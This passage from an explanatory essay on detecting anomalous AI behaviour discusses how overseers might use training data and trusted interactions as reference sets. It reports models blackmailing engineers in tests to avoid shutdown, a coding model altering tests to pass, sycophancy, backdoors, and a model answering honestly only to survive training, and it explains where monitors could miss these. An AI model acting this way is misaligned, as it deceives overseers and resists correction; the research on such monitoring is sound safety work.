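The rise from 45% to 51% doesn't clearly show that the model learned to prefer bad actions, since guessing would give 50%. No rise appeared in the other scenarios. The effect of the good examples is much clearer, and it persisted after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

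Similar concerns apply to current assistants. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude's 'Blackmail' Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, Anthropic believes the original source of this behavior was internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. If so, blackmail by an AI is a well-known plot, and a detector that compares behavior with the training corpus might not flag it as unusual.

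### Behavior learned by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model learns from its own text and actions, the resulting behavior may not match any document in the pretraining corpus, even though training produced it.

For example, a developer might reward a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. If the model changes a test so that it always passes, the model still receives the reward, and after many rounds this could become a habit. A search of the pretraining corpus might find nothing like it. But the search might also find nothing like a useful habit learned in the same way, such as trying an unusual input before declaring a program finished, so the overseer could not use novelty relative to the corpus to tell which habit was bad.

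If the developer kept records of the attempts, a search of them would find both habits. The cheating would then look familiar, so a novelty flag would miss a behavior that training had rewarded by mistake. Sycophancy can arise in a similar way. Johnston and colleagues suggest that models may learn it because flattery affects human raters without their noticing.

Behavior learned during fine-tuning is also harder to trace to its source. Grosse and colleagues explain that the result of fine-tuning depends heavily on what the model absorbed in pretraining and on how the training algorithm chooses among many possible solutions, and their method doesn't capture this dependence. For reinforcement learning, tracing would have to account for rewards as well as text, because the same attempt can become more or less likely depending on its reward.

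### The reference set an overseer would need

No single collection of text can serve as the standard for all these comparisons.

| Question | What to compare with |
|---|---|
| Is this input unfamiliar to the model? | Data from every stage of its training |
| Could training have produced this behavior? | The same data, plus the model's attempts during reinforcement learning and their scores |
| Did this output arise in the usual way? | Trusted interactions with the same model |
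| Is this behavior acceptable? | Rules or examples that people have judged, including bad ones |

Detecting unusual behavior depends most on the set of trusted interactions. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* defines an anomaly relative to such a set, so a mistake in the set changes what counts as normal. Keenan and colleagues stress that an overseer must trust both each output and how the model produced it. Their detector still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor trigger, but it would treat a habit that affected most of the examples as normal.

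ARC discusses a harder case, in which a model gives honest answers during training only because it expects this to help it survive. All of its training outputs would look trustworthy. ARC hopes that a detector could still flag when the model began to choose false answers strategically, because a different process would then explain how its answers vary. But this requires a precise account of what it means to explain a model's behavior, which ARC did not yet have.

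Comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it came from can reduce the need for trusted examples. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses changes in the weights to monitor behavior that fine-tuning added, and it needs no training or calibration data. Because the original model is the reference, the method is less suited to behavior already learned in pretraining, such as imitating a fictional AI.

The trusted set also has to include difficult cases. In Johnston and colleagues' science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy, trusted examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard test examples. Detection for Mistral was near chance, perhaps because even normal behavior on the test differed so much from the trusted examples. An overseer would face a similar problem if the trusted set contained only routine requests and users then made harder ones.

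When a flagged interaction turns out to be harmless, the overseer can add it to the trusted set after checking how the model produced it. Confirmed bad behavior belongs in a separate set. Keenan and colleagues suggest lowering the score of any output that correlates with known anomalies, which would let the overseer catch bad behavior that is no longer new.
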